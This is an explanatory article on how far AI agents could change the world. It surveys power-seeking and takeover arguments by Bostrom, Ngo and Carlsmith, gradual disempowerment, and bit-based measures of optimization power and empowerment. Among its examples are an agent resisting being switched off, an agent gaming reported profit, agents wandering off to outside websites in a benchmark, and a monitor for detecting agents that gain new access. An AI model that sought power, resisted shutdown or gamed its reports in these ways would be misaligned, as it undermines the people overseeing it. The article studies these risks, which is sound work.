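# How much an AI agent can reshape the world, given its capabilities and its goal-directed planning

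## What it means for an AI agent to change the world

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to what happens. Examples include programs that book travel, trade shares, or write and test software without step-by-step instructions. Agents vary widely in how much of the world they can change. A Go program moves stones on a board, while an agent with access to a company's bank account and email could change the working lives of thousands of people. Most of the possible changes are ordinary, such as a cheaper delivery route or a new drug, but the most extreme are catastrophic.

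### Where the question came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes the power of a mind as the ability to hit small targets in a large search space, which may contain possible futures (planning) or possible designs (invention). For example, a random arrangement of a car's parts will almost certainly not travel at all, so anyone who reliably turns parts into cars is steering the world into a tiny fraction of its possible states. Attempts to measure steering in bits start from this idea.

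In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom also argued that resources and better technology help with almost any goal, so agents with very different aims may seek both. In the extreme case, one agent gains what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

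*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) restated the worry for modern machine learning as the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) Human intelligence lets people run complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. Machines that did these things better than people could push humanity into second place. The argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will end up in control of humanity's future. The third premise mainly affects whether anyone would welcome the change, since an agent whose goals suited everybody could transform the world just as thoroughly.

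A year later, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises and gave each a rough probability. Carlsmith estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The report cites human beings as evidence that intelligent agency is a powerful force, with Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of what they have built. It also cautions that a single person with no education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The humans who reshaped the planet did so in groups with inherited culture and technology, so raw intelligence explains only part of what they did.

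### Agents, capabilities, goals and plans

Definitions of "agent" differ in how much they require of a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, set a stricter test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A simple thermostat fails this test because, if it were wired to a cooler instead of a heater, it would go on making a cold room colder. An AI system told to raise a company's profit passes because it would stop cutting prices if price cuts stopped bringing in customers. Neither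 definition requires consciousness or humanlike beliefs. Saying that an agent "tries" or "wants" something is shorthand for saying that a goal predicts its behaviour well.

A capability is something a system can do if it tries, whether or not it ever does. Harding and Sharadin defend a similar definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, where a model can do something if it would reliably succeed supposing it "tried". An agent that always declines to write a misleading advertisement may still be able to write one. Applying the definition also requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes in a list of text fragments and scores every fragment that might come next, and they treat the surrounding software as background conditions. This convention is sensible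 for comparing models, but it leaves out too much for assessing effects on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a hugely different profile depending on its tools and setting, so "agent" has to mean the whole working system, including the software and tools around the model.

An agent's goal is the standard by which it ranks outcomes. It pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only because they help it achieve other goals. The goal an agent pursues may also differ from its instructions. For example, an agent told to raise profit may have learned in training to raise *reported* profit, which creative accounting can increase without any change in actual profit. An agent uses an internal world model to predict the effects of its actions, and a plan is a course of action it chooses because it predicts that the result will serve its goal.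 Power is harder to define, but Carlsmith loosely describes it as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Examples include money, computing capacity, legal authority and a chief executive's trust.

### What an agent could do, what it tries to do, and what it causes anyway

What an AI agent will do depends on its motives as well as its abilities, but predictions about AI easily overlook the motives. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats Yudkowsky's parody of this mistake, which argues that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build ones the size of cities. An agent's potential for change includes everything it would bring about if it tried. For a capable profit-seeking agent, that includes bankrupting the company, which it has no reason to do.

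Some of the outcomes an agent causes are aims and others are by-products. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for telling them apart. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have left the garage standing if the insurance money had been certain to arrive anyway, so he intended the payout. He foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

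Under this test, means to an end are intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. If the profit agent closes a factory and the town loses its main employer, the job losses are a side effect, because the agent would close the factory even if the jobs would be lost anyway. If it lobbies for the repeal of a safety rule, it intends the repeal, even though it cares only about profit.

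Ward and colleagues' full definition of intention looks for the smallest set of outcomes that together account for a choice, since one outcome may not explain it. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would have been enough alone. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. If Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, he did not intend that death. Inferring intentions from behaviour alone is guaranteed to give the right answer only for an agent that chooses optimally however its circumstances change. Real agents make mistakes, so their behaviour is only evidence of what they intend.

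A change can grow larger if an agent intends it than if it is a by-product, because the agent will notice obstacles to its goal and work around them. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, and argues that systems which do not seek power can cause harm mainly within the limits of the power they already have. For any given agent, this is a reason to take intended change more seriously, but it is less reassuring about systems that already reach a great many people. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that scores 1 whenever a user watches and 0 otherwise. The user will watch anything that matches his taste or is addictive, so the algorithm can earn a perfect score by matching his taste or by feeding addiction. Its goal does not determine which of the two happens, and across millions of viewers the difference would be considerable.

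### Three properties behind deliberate large-scale change

Carlsmith concentrates on systems that combine three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it uses models of the world to work out which actions would serve its objectives, and then carries those actions out.
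- **Strategic awareness:** those models show with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

An agent that lacks advanced capability, planning or strategic awareness is less able to change the world deliberately. Without advanced capability, an agent pursuing profit might see that a cheaper battery would make its company a fortune but have no idea how to invent one. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request has only produced text. Under Carlsmith's definition, it is not a planner unless it chose that text to promote some objective, and someone else must carry out the steps and fix them when they fail. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the board and so can't plan for effects beyond it. Carlsmith's rough standard for strategic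 awareness is that a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and would use those predictions in planning.

Requiring an agent to outperform the best humans is stricter than necessary for large change, since a mediocre agent in charge of something important can do a lot. Carlsmith concedes that the standard is imprecise and that the tasks which confer power change as society does. A system that can only answer questions may have all three properties, and a system can have them without having long-term goals. In later work, Carlsmith set out further conditions for when such a system would seek power. In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were describing a new class of agents, which developers build by adding memory,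 tools and support for advanced reasoning to a large general-purpose model.

An AI can also gain power without aiming for it, for instance when humans hand it over. Ngo distinguishes this case from AIs that seek power as a means and AIs that seek it for its own sake. After three good quarters, for example, managers might give the profit agent the purchasing budget, and a year later it might be doing the hiring. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this idea to whole societies. Economies and other large social systems have always depended on people, which gave people some influence over them. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, humanity could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds an earlier stage,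 in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. It notes that in one account, AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. The criticism has some force because people could refuse or reverse each handover of control to AI, but it is weaker where a firm that refuses will lose its customers to one that does not.

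### How the factors limit and replace one another

How much an agent can change the world depends on its capability, the range of outcomes it can think of, the quality of its planning and execution, its goals and the constraints on them, its tools and resources, and the resistance it meets. To make a deliberate change, the agent must think of the outcome, prefer it, find a way to achieve it, have the means to do so, and overcome whatever stands in the way. A severe weakness in any one of these can limit how much the agent changes.

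Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scoring scheme illustrates both how an agent's power can be capped and how one strength can substitute for another. It rates an agent's efficacy, its power to affect things, from 0 to 5 by combining how much the agent can do within an environment with how consequential that environment is. In a "mediated" environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people.

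| What the agent can do there | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that can only observe scores 0, however important the setting. For agents that can act, a step towards a more consequential environment adds as much to the score as a step up in impact, so an agent with a few limited actions in the physical world scores the same as a considerably more effective one that has to work through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the numbers as a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured whether the two steps matter equally, but the pattern is plausible.

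One factor makes up for another when the agent can convert the first into the second. An agent with money can hire skill, and Bostrom notes that one with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. A persuasive agent can obtain permissions, and one that can easily retry can manage with less foresight, provided failures do little damage. An AI financial adviser that may only recommend trades has far less direct effect than one that executes them, but if its clients follow every recommendation, its overall effect is nearly as large. Other factors can't make up for a missing idea or motive. However much money an agent has, it can't use it to pursue an outcome that neither it nor anyone it consults has thought of, and being more skilled doesn't give it a reason to do more than its goal requires.

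The profit agent's options widen as its abilities, resources and planning horizon grow. If it writes well and has access to the advertising copy, it can reword an advertisement. If it can also run experiments and plan over several weeks, it can reset the company's prices. With competence in engineering and logistics, it can redesign the product and find new suppliers, and with a large budget and the authority to sign contracts, it could buy a competitor. An agent that also considers the market's rules changeable, has a goal that reaches years ahead, and has no constraints that rule out politics might try to change the law by paying for research, drafting a bill and campaigning for it. By then rival firms are lobbying against the bill, and the legislature may take years to vote.

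## Measuring how strongly an agent steers outcomes

An agent that gets a law changed has steered the world further than one that rewords an advertisement, but saying how much further requires a measure. Researchers have proposed two main ones. Optimization power compares the result an agent achieves with what would have happened by default. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what happens next, regardless of what the agent wants. Researchers usually express both in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

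### Optimization power

Yudkowsky set out the measure in two essays, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the total. A small fraction means that the agent hit a small target. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

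optimization power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose the profit agent faces eight possible results and achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best result would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction, so a score of 20 bits means that only one in 2²⁰ possible results, or about one in a million, is at least as good as the one achieved.

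The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add scores from unrelated tasks. An agent that hits a 1/4 target (2 bits) in one task and a 1/8 target (3 bits) in an unrelated one has hit a joint target of 1/32 (5 bits).

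Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they seldom are, and it breaks down if there are infinitely many. The more general version therefore starts from a default distribution, meaning the probability each outcome would have without the agent's efforts:

optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good)

A score of 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing at least this well was 1/4. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, extends the definition to actions with uncertain results by averaging the scores of the possible outcomes. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, a gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes gets 1.5 bits, the average of 3 for the best and 0 for the worst.

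Yudkowsky also reads the score as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be to someone who assumed that no optimizer was at work. A high score is then evidence that there is one. However, a commenter on the essay points out that if any optimizer in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. This is a problem for detecting unknown agents, but matters less for scoring a known one.

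The formula doesn't measure effort, so an agent that tries every possibility in turn scores as well as one that guesses right immediately. Yudkowsky proposes measuring intelligence by dividing the score by the resources used. Another commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. The undivided score is better for measuring how much an agent can change, because the outcome is the same whether money or cleverness produced it. It can be hard to decide which agent the score belongs to, though. Yudkowsky concedes that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as the builders.

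### Defaults, rankings and easy wishes

The score depends heavily on the default. Suppose the profit agent earns its company £10 million. That is 1 bit of optimization power if the default is the previous managers, who had an even chance of doing as well, and 10 bits if the default is prices set at random, which would do as well once in 1,024 tries. Another weakness of the counting version is that the score depends on which outcomes are listed. Adding eight kinds of bankruptcy to the original list of eight outcomes raises the score of the second-best result from 2 bits to 3, although the agent has done nothing differently.

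The formula also ignores the size of the differences between outcomes and uses only their order. Suppose profits of £0, £99 million and £100 million are equally likely. The middle one scores 0.58 bits, and would still score 0.58 if it were £1 million. The formula can therefore rank the agent's options wrongly. A guaranteed £99 million scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between nothing and £100 million averages 0.79 bits, even though its average profit is only £50 million.

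A different problem, raised in a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that an outcome can count for many bits even when it is easy to achieve. If one button grants the agent's greatest wish and another dispenses a taco, both are equally easy to press, but the wish counts for far more bits. Similarly, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a measure of the agent's contribution should reflect that.

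A better default distribution seems to solve this. Tacos are improbable in deserts, so getting one there would score more, while a wish-granting button within reach makes the wish probable, so getting it would score less. The commenter replies that finding the right default is "the entire problem", because it requires knowing in advance which results are hard for which agents in which places. This is a real difficulty for measuring skill, but a less serious one for measuring potential for change, since an agent next to such a button can get its wish.

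### Attempts to include utilities

A utility function is the obvious remedy for the ranking problem. It assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is for the agent. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change a sound measure of steering either. An early measure by Alex Altair, based on how fast utility changes, failed this test.

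MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. Their score depends on what share of the default expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but changing the worst outcome does. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 50 and 100, achieving the best scores 0.58 bits. Adding a catastrophe with zero probability and an enormous negative utility raises that to almost 1.58 bits, even though an event that can't happen shouldn't affect an agent's score. They conclude that such a catastrophe could make the score arbitrarily low, but by their own definition the score approaches the one that uses only the ranking of outcomes.

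The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, which converts the utility function into a probability distribution. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code based on that distribution. The conversion is mathematically sound, but the difference in bits between two actions equals their difference in expected utility. The scale of utility is arbitrary, and doubling every utility would double the difference in bits.

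These failures have a general cause. Suppose a measure must vary smoothly, stay the same when utilities are shifted or rescaled, equal zero when expected utility stays at its default, rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a gamble as the average of its outcomes' scores. Any measure that meets all these requirements is expected utility, counted from the default in some chosen unit. For example, one could report the profit agent's expected gain as a fraction of the gap between last year's profit and a rival's. This is a sensible business statistic, but it adds nothing to the concept of utility. Dropping the requirement about gambles allows other measures, such as the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have produced an equally good expected result, but these still need a default.

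MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a measure that uses utilities and ignores their scale. It scores how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random, which is different from how strongly the agent steers outcomes. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. (These figures are in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing the goal helps just as much in predicting its behaviour. The score doesn't depend on the stakes, so an agent making a single choice between war and peace could also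 score at most 0.69.

### Empowerment

Calculating optimization power requires knowing the agent's preferences. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure that would apply to any body or machine without a utility function designed for each case. They treated an agent's actions as a communication channel into the world. An action made a difference if an observer can tell from the later state of the world which action the agent took.

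The formal definition uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Writing A for the action, S′ for the later state and H for uncertainty (entropy), it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ given A)

Empowerment is the largest mutual information I(A; S′) between action and resulting state that an agent can achieve from its current state by varying how often it takes each action. If every action leads to the same result, empowerment is zero. If each of eight actions reliably leads to a different result, it is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Empowerment is thus the logarithm of the effective number of different results the agent can bring about.

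Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why empowerment is defined as the largest mutual information over all action distributions. In their example, an agent has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to state 1 and one of which leads to state 2. If it chooses uniformly at random, it ends up in state 1 99% of the time, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, which makes the agent look almost powerless. If it instead chooses the unusual action with probability one half and splits the other half among the remaining 99, both states are equally likely. The mutual information is then log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is exactly 1 bit and reflects the two outcomes the agent can choose between. This distribution is only used to measure what the agent could do, and the agent isn't expected to act this way.

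The difference grows when an agent plans several steps ahead and many action sequences end in the same inescapable state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with two actions has 32 possible five-step sequences, most of which lead there. Choosing uniformly among the sequences gives an effective 1.14 outcomes, while empowerment still gives 2.

Empowerment is high in positions that people would also regard as strong. Jung and colleagues calculated it for a taxi on a five-by-five grid, looking three steps ahead, without specifying that the taxi's purpose was to carry passengers. It ranged from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or from roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Corners scored low and the centre scored high. A square scored higher when a passenger was waiting there, because the taxi could then do something new.

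Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical because the computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences, and ten possible actions at each of five steps already make 100,000 sequences. The answer also depends on how finely one distinguishes states. In a continuous world without noise, every tiny difference in movement produces a different result, so *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) keeps empowerment finite by setting a resolution or assuming some noise in observation.

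An agent may also be wrong about its own influence. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the control an agent could have in principle "objective" empowerment and the control it believes it has "subjective" empowerment. If the profit agent has authority to sign contracts but no record of this in its instructions, its objective empowerment is higher than its subjective empowerment. If it thinks customers read its emails when they actually delete them unread, its subjective empowerment is too high.

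### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026; first appeared in 2025) applies the idea to agents that act through text. It measures "effective" empowerment, the mutual information between the actions an agent takes and the states that follow. This measure leaves out the maximization, so it reflects how much influence the agent exercises, which may be less than it could exercise.

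The method starts with records of what an agent saw and did. For each action, the researchers pick an observation from some random number of steps later. They convert the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. They then train a neural network to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys, once given only the current observation and once given the action too. The more the action improves the network's scores, the more it influenced what came later. The calculation uses no information about goals or success, although the researchers gave the agents tasks to get them to act.

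They first checked the method on two puzzles small enough for direct calculation: the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between rods, and moving around a grid with obstacles. The estimates matched the direct calculations well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents had much less influence when they weren't instructed to reason step by step. In the grid, their empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

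The more realistic tests ran four language models on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. In three of its four areas (a code-sharing site, a discussion forum and the management pages of an online shop), empowerment rose with task performance, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shop's customer pages showed no such relationship, perhaps because the agents could find the right pages but struggled to reason about prices. The correlation across all four areas combined was only 0.39, but this was still higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for simpler measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were.

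An agent can affect its surroundings without getting closer to its goal, so in some cases a high empowerment score reflected useless activity. Alibaba's Qwen model did badly on the forum tasks but scored well on empowerment because in 40% of its attempts it left for outside websites, including the real Reddit. On a customer-service test for retail, where every model failed almost all the tasks, smaller models scored higher than large ones because they made up invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages counted as influence.

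The measure did better at detecting when an agent gained access to something. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on one of the shop's pages and required agents to log in. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short memory, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones (true mutual information is never negative on average, but the estimate can be). Agents received no reward for logging in, so this kind of monitor might detect an agent gaining new powers that nobody had thought to look for.

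The theoretical case for treating empowerment as a sign of general ability rests on the strong assumption that rewards are spread uniformly over the states of the environment, so that no kind of state is more likely to be valuable than another. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state and favours better actions in a particular mathematical way. Under these assumptions, if the agent looks far enough ahead, the square root of its empowerment is at most a constant times its expected reward, so high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. But real goals are far from uniform. The owner of an online shop cares about a few states, such as a completed sale, and hardly at all about which of the site's thousand pages is open. Song and colleagues give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

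### Comparing the two measures

Optimization power scores a result against a goal. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has, whether or not the agent uses it well, and can be calculated without specifying a goal. The table gives both measures for some simple cases, assuming that all outcomes are equally likely by default and that the agent's actions always work.

| Situation | Optimization power | Empowerment |
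|---|---|---|
| An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes picks its favourite | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The same agent picks its least favourite by mistake | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| An agent can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, and doesn't care about any of them | 0 bits | 9 bits |
| An agent solves a thoroughly scrambled Rubik's Cube | 65 bits | 65 bits |
| An agent sets a two-way switch that decides whether the world survives | 1 bit | 1 bit |

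The seven switches come from *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which compares empowerment with the ability to attain goals. A robot decides which controls will respond to a person. It can activate the switches, which gives the person 9 bits of empowerment but no way to attain any of four possible goals. Or it can activate controls that let the person attain whichever of those goals they have. With these controls, the person can do 13 distinguishable things over three steps (reach one of the four goals at one of three moments, or reach none), which gives them only 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore activate the switches and leave the person unable to attain any of the goals.

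Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent that can reliably attain whichever of N mutually exclusive goals it chooses must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment, so four goals require at least 2 bits. High empowerment is therefore necessary for flexible control but doesn't guarantee it. Across 50,000 randomly generated situations, empowerment and a score based on goal attainment were correlated but often differed on which situation was best. These results apply to a limited period, a fully visible environment and a list of goals chosen in advance. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2019) presents a measure called POWER, which also takes account of goals, by averaging over many that an agent might have. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's performance over many environments.

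The last two rows of the table show the main obstacle to measuring influence on the whole world. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so solving one takes 65 bits of steering, while saving the world with a switch takes 1. Bits count how many alternatives an agent has excluded, or could choose between, not how much they differ. The concept of a "powerful optimization process" may be all one needs to discuss AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, as Yudkowsky argued in *Optimization*, but a figure in bits would also need some weighting for what is at stake, and people disagree about such weightings.

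Even with an agreed weighting, we would still have a lot to find out. To calculate optimization power, we would need the probability of every future the world might have had without the agent. Yudkowsky accepts that it can't be calculated exactly for most real problems and offers it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. To calculate empowerment, we would need a model of how the whole world responds to each sequence of actions, a date for measuring the results, and a decision about how much detail counts. If the position of every dust particle counts, a person with a broom has enormous empowerment. Much of politics and business works by influencing what other agents believe and decide, which Song and colleagues say their measure doesn't capture.

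To score the profit agent on its new law, one would need to know how likely the legislature would have been to pass it, or something the agent liked better, without the agent's campaign. If that probability were one in four, the agent would score 2 bits, whether the law affected a single factory or every worker in the country.

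## Breadth and depth of capability

An agent's breadth is the number and variety of domains in which it is competent, and its depth is how well it performs within one domain, usually compared with human experts. Getting a law changed, for example, takes legal drafting, economics and a sense of what legislators will accept, so an agent that excelled at only one would need a lot of help.

### What depth can do alone and what breadth adds

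A system with great depth and no breadth can still matter if its one domain is important enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, judge it better at this than the world's top scientists. A system that did the reverse, designing proteins with whatever shape its users wanted, might lead to new drugs and industrial enzymes without any knowledge of money or politics. The program Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, but it has changed little outside chess.

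An AI system that designs proteins depends on people to choose a disease, make the molecule, test it on patients and convince a regulator. Companies and laboratories already do this work, so the system can have a large effect without broad capabilities. But if a company or laboratory can't complete its part, the system can't take over.

Breadth lets an agent connect domains. Bees build honeycomb and beavers build dams, each very well, but neither can study the other's work and combine the two. A human engineer who knew about both could design a dam reinforced with honeycomb cells. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of domains. Ten domains make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most of these pairs are probably useless, but it is hard to tell which without knowing both domains.

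Plans that cross domains also need competence at every step. Suppose the profit agent wants to sell a cheaper battery. It must invent the battery, set up a factory, agree terms with suppliers, satisfy safety inspectors and find customers. Suppose also that it gets one independent try at each stage, and succeeds 10% of the time with suppliers and 95% of the time at each of the other four. The whole plan then works about 8% of the time. Perfecting the four strong stages would increase that only to 10%, while succeeding with suppliers 50% of the time would increase it to 41%.

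In real plans, an agent can usually work around a weakness. It could approach another supplier, hire a negotiator, or choose a design that uses only standard parts. To do so deliberately, it must notice the weakness. Morris and colleagues say that a test of general intelligence should cover, among other abilities, knowing when to ask for help. Breadth doesn't guarantee a large effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to change a whole society, a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

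### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for general ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job, and the rewards define the goal. An agent's score is

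Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

The cap on rewards addresses how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent has 90 and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a number of turns at which to compare agents, so they limit the total reward available in each environment and let its timing vary between environments. Some environments therefore favour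 haste and others patience.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, or with 58 under a complicated formula that fits the first four numbers equally well. The weighting favors agents that predict 10, as intelligent agents do.

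IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which has little weight. Legg and Hutter expect it to score lower than even a simple program that records which actions tended to bring rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every possible environment into account, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, but one could estimate it by testing an agent in a random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts a usable version, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) uses games as the test environments. Rankings can also change with the reference machine (roughly, the programming language) used to measure complexity, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly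 intelligent agents.

The weighting is a bigger obstacle to using the formula to judge how much an agent could change the world. The formula gives complicated environments very little weight, so success in an economy or a legislature counts for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specializes in processing sensory information. Yet humans have changed the world far more than those algorithms have.

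### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead rate systems on a grid of performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Their examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
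| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so it counted as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues thought the first Competent general system might bring rapid social change.

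Unlike universal intelligence, the grid can account for the kind of importance AlphaFold has. It is harder to apply to general systems, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that the choice of benchmarks and any revision of the levels remain tied to the company that wrote the levels. The grid also has only two columns, so it has no obvious place for a system that is competent at a third of human work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use several levels of generality for agents.

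A rating describes what a system could achieve, which may be more than its users achieve with it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but suggest it may have been only Competent in practice because most people found it hard to write good instructions.

### Scores for separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It breaks this down into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, using a theory of human intelligence that psychologists have developed from more than a century of test results.

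| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
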